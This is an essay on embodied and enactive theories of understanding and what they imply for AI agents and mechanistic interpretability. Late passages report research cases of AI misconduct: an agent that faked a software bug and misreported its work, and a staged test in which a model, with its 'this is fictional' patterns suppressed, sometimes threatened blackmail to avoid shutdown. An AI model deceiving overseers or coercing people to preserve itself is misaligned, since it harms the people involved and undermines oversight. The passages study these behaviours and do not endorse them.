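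A walker who photographs the arrow and asks a model about it may learn more than she would have worked out alone. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the walker and the model together could be the system that understands. But this leaves open what the model contributed. A good map would also help her understand where the path goes, and Adams and Aizawa's objection to treating coupled things as parts of a mind applies to both the map and the model. The pair may also lack a single set of concerns. Noller discusses critics who point out that many digital systems serve the interests of the companies that run them, which may conflict with the user's. So it is easier to say that the walker has concerns and uses a product designed partly with other people's concerns in mind.

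### Giving a machine something to regulate

If AI systems lack stakes, engineers might try to build some in. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots out of soft, vulnerable materials, with sensors that monitor their own condition, so that a robot would have to look after itself. Akila Kadambi, Damasio and their colleagues have since argued that models which handle images and text need "internal embodiment", meaning internal states and drives, as well as interaction with the outside world.

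Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed in 2014 how such a drive could guide learning. In a simple version with one internal variable, *h*, and a target value, *h\**, the reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the variable closer to its target:

reward = |*h\** − *h*(before)| − |*h\** − *h*(after)|

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a target charge of 100%, is down to 30%, and earns a reward equal to the amount by which it closes the gap. Returning to its dock and charging to 80% earns 70 − 20 = 50. Cleaning another room instead and dropping to 10% earns 70 − 90 = −20. A robot that learns from these rewards will tend to return to its dock in time, and whether an action is good will depend on the robot's internal state, as it does for an animal that has or hasn't eaten.

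Training a robot to keep its battery near a target charge gives it something like adaptivity, but an engineer could change the target to 0%, and the same robot would learn to run its battery flat. The target guides the robot's behavior but need not have anything to do with what keeps it running. Even a flat battery does the robot little harm, because it works as before once somebody plugs it in. A designer may still be able to give a machine real stakes, because evolution set the temperature that our bodies try to maintain, and we had no control over that either. To satisfy an enactivist, the machine would have to regulate a variable that its continued existence depends on, and do much of the work of maintaining itself.

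*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) tries to meet this demand in the case of language. It treats Birhane and McGann's three features as conditions an artificial agent could satisfy. Existing agents that make strategic use of language take part in exchanges but have no body and nothing at risk, while computer models of autopoiesis have a body and are precarious but don't use language. The proposed agent is mortal. Conversations benefit or harm the same body that takes part in them, and these consequences affect how the agent later responds to language.

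If such an agent exists only in a simulation, critics will say that it doesn't really die, just as simulated rain doesn't really make anything wet. Enactivists can't dismiss the agent as easily, because they define a living system by its organisation, not its material. But they can argue that the computer maintains the simulated body, so the body doesn't maintain itself. I think a physical robot that repaired its own parts would be a much better candidate than either the vacuum cleaner or the simulation.

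Even that robot's needs would not be enough for it to understand a sign. If somebody had scratched "power 2 km" on the rock, the message would matter to a robot with a low battery, just as "hut" matters to a tired walker, but the robot would still have to recognise that someone had put the words there to inform whoever came by. A bacterium has its life at stake, yet it understands no signs. Sense-making gives an observer its own concerns, but to read a maker's intention, the observer has to work out somebody else's.

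### Whether using tools closes the loop

Unlike enactivism, sensorimotor theory doesn't require a perceiver to be alive. An LLM agent with tools seems to partly meet the theory's requirements. It issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. If it deletes a file and then lists the folder's contents, the file no longer appears. These relations between action and result are as lawful as the one between turning one's head and seeing the room slide past, although they involve no muscles or sense organs.

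Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools give an agent a kind of body and environment. They liken a bare LLM to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. An agent that writes notes and later rereads them changes the conditions for its next action, so it no longer simply reacts to a prompt. In 2024 they doubted that such an agent would work well without a person to catch errors, since a system baking a cake could get 98% of the recipe right and still leave eggshells in the mixture and put it in the fridge.

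Small errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. With a 98% chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But an agent that checks results after each step can find and correct its mistakes, and agents have become much better at long tasks. Feedback therefore helps, as a sensorimotor theorist would expect.

Congdon (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse*, still concludes that AI agents are not embodied. He sees a clear line between the LLM and its environment, whereas in embodied cognition the body is supposed to be part of the cognitive process. The line seems less clear for an agent's notes. If the paper on which someone writes and rereads notes is part of her thinking, it is hard to exclude the file that does the same job for the agent. Someone who thinks the paper is only an aid can say the same of the file. The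 more important limitation is that the standard of success still comes from outside the agent. In Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran's terms, the agent has a sensorimotor environment and habits of moving through it, but a user usually decides which of its patterns count as coordination.

So a tool-using agent has a sensorimotor loop in a modest sense, but has nothing at stake. Its abilities are therefore a useful test of the first premise. When an agent looks for a fault in a program, it can run the program to see what it does, but not what it was meant to do. If a shop's software applies a discount twice, that could be a mistake or a generous offer. To tell which, the agent has to use the names the programmer chose, the comments, the tests and what shops normally want. If it fixes the accidental double discount and leaves a deliberate one alone, including in programs unlike any in its training,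 it has distinguished what the programmer intended from what the program does, without having a living body or caring whether the shop makes money.

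## What the theories imply for interpreting AI systems

A researcher who finds an odd pattern of activity inside an LLM can't ask its author what it was meant to do, as a programmer could with an odd line in somebody else's code, because nobody wrote the pattern. There may be no intention behind it to recover. The researcher also has to describe the pattern in words that people developed for talking about human lives.

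### Function without a designer

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Developers choose the structure, the data and the measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. The developers intend the whole system to do something, perhaps to help users, but they usually have no intention for any individual feature, which is a pattern of internal activity that goes with some property of the input. Such a feature forms during training, without anyone putting it there to communicate something.

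A feature can still have a function. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's, what a state represents depends on why the system came to use it. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the boiler, a function an engineer gave it. An animal that learns to pick hanging fruit also has an inner state that correlates with fruit and triggers reaching, but that state acquired its function through learning, because reaching when the state occurred got the animal fruit. Grzankowski thinks states in trained networks could acquire functions in a similar way.

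The interpreter then adds a label, which may match neither the developers' aim nor the function.

| Inner state | Developers' aim for the network | What training probably kept the state for | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit that OpenAI found in 2017 | Predicting the next character of product reviews | Whatever in a review's tone helps to predict the next characters | "Sentiment" |
| A pattern in Othello-GPT | Predicting legal moves in the board game Othello | Keeping track of whose disc is on a square | At first "black" or "white", later "mine" or "yours" |

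Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, without being shown the board. Kenneth Li and his colleagues searched the network for patterns representing black and white discs, and found them only with a fairly complicated decoder. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found much simpler patterns by looking for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each once the board is described from that player's side. Labeling discs by color was reasonable for a spectator, but the network used the information in terms of whose turn it was.

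Designers sometimes intend a network's internal patterns to serve a particular purpose. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on its principles when interrupted during a task. They hoped that the related concepts would then be active even without an interruption. In a test where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 patterns linked to words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose back to 0.22. This is fairly good evidence that the patterns do what they were meant to do.

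### What researchers mean by "representation"

Whether a feature represents anything depends on what a representation is, and people who study brains are unsure. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 people and analysed the answers of 520 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. A very large majority agreed that cognition involves representations. Respondents also read short accounts of brain recordings, such as an area responding when somebody sees a face, and rated descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

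The neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain area "responded to" or "processed" the face. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represented" the face. Their answers clustered around the middle and differed only slightly between disciplines, so the survey found shared uncertainty rather than a dispute between rival camps.

Whether the response came from one neuron or a whole area made little difference to whether people called it a representation. Adding that a wider network used the response had no detectable effect. Psychologists were more willing to call the response a representation if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses. When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, although most philosophers think that something can only be a representation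 if it can be wrong.

Favela and Machery suggest reforming the concept of representation or dropping it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary of the same title, objects that the survey's design can't support this and that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Middlebrooks, in the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), summarises a similar objection from the philosopher Rosa Cao, that researchers may use the word confidently in ways the survey did not capture. Vilarroya also observed in an earlier survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), that the lack of a definition had not held up research. Participants who gave middling answers to short descriptions may just have been sensibly cautious. The result about use is harder to dismiss, because participants had information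 about use and it made no difference to their answers.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in an artificial network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test these conditions, respectively, by reading the activity, removing it, and changing it to see whether the network makes the corresponding mistake.

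### Finding, labelling and testing a feature

A common procedure uses sparse autoencoders, which Chlapanis and colleagues applied to emotion and the senses. It might, for example, find a feature for spiders.

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activity at one layer, or stage of processing.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from a small number of features.
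3. They collect the passages in which one feature is most active. If these are about webs, fangs and eight legs, a person or another model labels the feature "spider".
4. They check the label on new passages, looking for spiders that the feature misses and for other things that activate it.
5. They change the feature while the model answers a question, and see whether the answer changes as the label predicts.

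Without the last step, the label is based only on a correlation. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a model may encode information it does not use.

Their own method begins with the word and looks for the pattern. It is called the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives that shows how each output of a system responds to each input. For layer ℓ they compute

J*ₗ* = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

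where h(ℓ) is the activity at that layer and h(final) the activity at the last one, at the same position in the text or a later one. They average over a thousand prompts, because a word may be linked to some pattern in one passage only by accident. Multiplying the model's current activity by J*ₗ* and applying its normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that they find in this way the J-space.

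Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the tests in plainer terms. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The lens shows "spider" partway through the processing, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". In another test, the researchers replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and it answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Replacing a pattern that stood only for "the country whose capital is Paris" would probably not have changed all four answers.

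### Intervening and exploring

This last step clearly resembles exploring an object by moving. A researcher changes something, observes what follows, and gradually learns how one depends on the other. O'Regan and Noë's engineers did the same with their levers and dials. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead describe interpretability researchers as naturalists who study a mathematical object by experiment. These researchers have an advantage over naturalists and animals because they can repeat a prompt exactly and change a single number while holding everything else in the network fixed. The simulated rat's head needed somebody else to hold the lights still.

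Intervening on a network changes it, whereas leaning to one side to see more of a tomato leaves the tomato as it was. Making a feature twenty times stronger may put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. If the network then writes only about spiders, the researcher has mostly learned how an abnormal network behaves. Anthropic's researchers reduced this risk by replacing one pattern with another of equal strength, but its combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unusual.

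Mastery in O'Regan and Noë's sense is know-how, whereas a researcher who interprets a model usually ends up with a graph or a sentence she can pass on to a colleague. Someone who spent months with an interactive tool might develop a feel for a model's activity, as radiologists do for scans. A sensorimotor theorist could reasonably count that as mastery, but few published findings depend on such a feel.

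Intervening on a feature doesn't settle what the feature is for. Suppose that suppressing a model's spider feature leaves it unable to state how many legs spiders have. Training may have kept the feature because it helps with spiders, or because it helps with all small animals that people fear. Grzankowski mentions the old debate about whether a frog's brain represents flies, shadows or food, on which biologists made progress by devising more specific experiments. Interpreters can do the same by testing the feature with scorpions and snakes. If they have copies of the network from earlier in its training, they can also check when the feature appeared and which errors became rarer at that point.

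### Whether people will misread machine concepts

Embodied and enactive theories give a reason to expect mistakes when people choose labels. The argument can be put together like this:

1. People's concepts, and their words for them, grew out of having a human body and living among other people.
2. A model that has neither will sort some things differently.
3. An interpreter who gives one of the model's concepts an ordinary name will expect it to work as the human concept does.
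4. So where the two differ, the interpreter will misread the model.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, defend something close to the last two steps. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, but they don't derive it from machines' lack of a body. They think researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, and that new words would help. If OpenAI had called its unit "sentiment-M" (M for machine), the name would have reminded everyone that what the unit represents probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

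Their best evidence that the concepts differ comes from games. Lisa Schut and her colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. This supports the second step, but it counts against the idea that a shared body is necessary for understanding such concepts. The grandmasters shared chess with AlphaZero, but they had no more of a body in common with it than anyone else does. An enactivist can fairly reply that a shared practice made the teaching possible, but then the "way of life" that an interpreter has to share can be as narrow as playing chess.

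Hewitt and colleagues also added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google model. For each word, they adjusted only the numbers that represent it until prompts containing it got the responses they wanted. One word was meant to make responses more varied. Random guesses from 1 to 9 have a 69% chance of hitting a particular number within ten tries. Gemma picked 5 and 7 so often that its chance was only about 20% after a hundred tries, and adding the new word to the prompt greatly increased that chance.

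Another word was meant to capture what Gemma treats as a good response. The researchers trained the word on pairs of responses that Gemma had scored high and low. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma refused one request for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, citing safety.

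The new words help people control a model's responses, but they have not yet done much to help people understand the model. To find out what "good" meant for Gemma, Hewitt and colleagues read the responses and described them in ordinary English, as effusive and rich in language. They accept that a long description in existing words might capture any machine concept, but argue that a short word is easier to reuse and combine. That is a good reason to coin words, but it does not support the much stronger claim in their title, that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary.

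Interpreters can correct for the risk described in the third step. Landau and Gleitman learned what Kelli, the blind child, meant by "look" by watching what she did, and interpreters can test a label in the same way. The risk is probably greatest for labels that name sensations and feelings, such as those given to features that seem to track smell.

### Networks that resemble one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and his colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. Using captioned pictures, they compared which pictures a vision model placed close together with which captions a language model placed close together. More capable language models matched vision models better, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, if each model lists an item's ten nearest neighbours, the two lists share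 one or two. Huh and his colleagues left open whether this is a strong resemblance obscured by noise or a weak one.

Any resemblance between a model of pictures and a model of text is some evidence against the second step, because it suggests that systems with different inputs can arrive at similar groupings. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so the resemblance may come from human ways of sorting things. Two networks can also resemble each other without resembling people, in which case the resemblance wouldn't make either one easier to label.

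Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will close the gap with people. They point out that tiny changes to an input, which people would ignore, can still cause a network to make serious errors, and that superhuman systems will by definition do things people don't know how to do. The first point is convincing. The second fits AlphaZero, but a system could also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and with fewer mistakes.

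### Ordinary words inside a model

The Jacobian lens is better evidence against the argument, because it concerns what a model does with a concept as well as how it arranges things. The pattern labelled "France" led to the inferences people would draw from the word. When Anthropic's researchers removed the active contents of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. So an important part of its reasoning seems to depend on concepts that ordinary words name rather well.

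However, the method starts from the model's vocabulary, so it could hardly have found concepts without a name. It also misses concepts that need more than one token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit). "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two entries. Only a few dozen concepts are in the J-space at any moment, and they make up under 10% of the model's activity. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish, so whatever enables it to do that lies outside the pattern labelled "Spanish". If there are concepts as unfamiliar as Hewitt and colleagues expect, they may well lie outside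 the labelled patterns too.

A familiar word can also suggest too much. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the lens often showed "damn" and words about failure. Each appeared in more than 80% of trials, compared with 30% or fewer before the model had its assistant training. Anthropic describes this as though Claude were recognising its own lapse, but the paper calls that interpretation speculative, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to any failure to follow it. In a person, "damn" usually goes with brief annoyance, which includes a change in the body. The lens shows only a pattern that makes the word more likely, so one of Hewitt and colleagues' new words seems appropriate here.

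Anthropic developed the model, the method and the interpretation, so outside checks matter. It published a set of commentaries, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). According to the introduction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, find many parallels with human thought, but list the lack of a body among the differences that call for caution.

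On balance, the argument from embodiment gives more reason to distrust particular labels than to conclude that AI systems generally fail to understand. "Spider" and "France" did well because much of what can be inferred from them appears in text. Words whose human meaning includes how something feels need more testing before anyone relies on them.

### What behaviour leaves open

Grzankowski argues that researchers can't establish understanding from behaviour alone. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 problems inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, he says, we trust the result partly because we know her brain is like an adult's. We also have some evidence of this kind about crows. The same score is weaker evidence for an LLM, which has a different makeup and was trained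 on much of the internet.

He illustrates this with a small model, GPT-2 Small, which has to finish a sentence in which John and Mary have gone to the shops and John gives some milk to somebody. The model correctly answers "Mary". Kevin Wang and his colleagues traced how it does this and found that, roughly, it lists the names, drops any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains. Nothing in this procedure involves giving, or the fact that people rarely give things to themselves.

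A behavioural test with a better sentence would also have exposed the trick. If Mary thanks John before he hands over the milk, both names appear twice and the rule gives no answer, but any English speaker still says "Mary". Investigators used behavioural tests in this way to discover that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reading people's faces. But somebody has to think of the right test, and looking inside the system suggests which one to try.

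Evidence from inside a model can sometimes also change how we interpret its good behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged situation in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have had other effects too, but the result makes the original good behaviour less reassuring.

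An explanation may correctly predict what a model will do but be wrong about how the model does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's own. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which an LLM's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer.

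An enactivist would agree with Grzankowski that a test score isn't enough to show understanding, but would object to looking for understanding inside the system. On the enactive view, an inner state matters because of its part in the life of a whole organism, and no amount of detail about a network's activity can supply such a life. The enactivist could adopt his point about the child and say that we trust her behaviour because she has a living body and responds to us, not because anyone has examined her brain. Radical enactivists would also reject the step he takes from Dretske. Hutto and Myin accept that selection can direct a state towards something, but deny that this is enough to give the state content that is true or false of that thing.

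Neither reply undermines the experiments. A radical enactivist can describe the spider result in purely causal terms, by saying that replacing a pattern changes the model's answer, and the survey suggests that many neuroscientists would be comfortable with that. But the causal description still has to distinguish GPT-2 Small's trick with names from a process that depends on who gave what to whom. An enactivist who declines to look inside the model will find that difference harder to explain, and the difference affects how far to trust the system.

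### Reading a robot's movements

Robots have bodies, so researchers can use them to test directly whether people understand a machine better when it moves like a human. The weaker brain response to an artificial hand doesn't measure how well people understand what the hand is doing.

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished two qualities of robot movement in 2013. A movement is predictable if it is what people expect once they know the goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can quickly work it out. In their model, an observer assumes that the robot avoids wasted effort:

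P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−wasted effort)

The wasted effort for a goal is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed from the start. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot is reaching for the right-hand of two cups. If it takes the direct route, halfway through it has wasted nothing if its goal is the right cup, and 0.5 if its goal is the left one. An observer who first thought both equally likely should now be 62% confident that it wants the right cup. If the robot instead swings out to the right, it might waste 0.5 for the right cup and 2 for the left, which makes the movement less efficient but more legible, raising the observer's confidence to 82%. Dragan and her colleagues reported in 2015 that people worked more fluently alongside a robot with legible movements than one with predictable movements, and that movements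 planned only to do the job could harm coordination.

On this account, an observer can recognise the robot's goal without simulating its movement, but she needs some idea of which movements are hard for the robot. A straight reach is easy for a human arm, but a strange-looking curve may be easier for an arm with differently placed joints. Someone who judges the robot by her own body will misread an efficient movement as a hint. Having a similar body would help even without simulation, because the observer would know roughly what is hard for the robot, but she could also learn this by watching.

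Judging weight is a closer test of simulation. A heavy box usually takes longer to lift than a light one. Antonia Hamilton and her colleagues found in 2007 that people who judge weight from films of lifting rely mostly on how long the lift takes, although in real lifts the time spent gripping the box is a better guide. This fits poorly with direct matching, because an observer who replayed the whole action in her own motor system should have made better use of the grip time.

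In 2014 Alessandra Sciutti and her colleagues designed a humanoid robot's lifting movements around the cues people use to judge weight. Without any training, people judged the weights about as well from watching the robot as from watching a person, so the lifter didn't need a living body or muscles like theirs. But the researchers had built the human cues into the robot. A strong enough motor can lift a full bottle and an empty one at the same speed, and anyone who relied on experience of human lifting would then think they weighed the same.

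To find out whether the human shape matters, experimenters could have a humanoid arm and a simple hoist lift the same objects at matching speeds. If people did equally well with both, the timing would be enough. If they did better with the arm, experimenters could next test people born without arms, who have often watched others lift with their arms but have never done it themselves.
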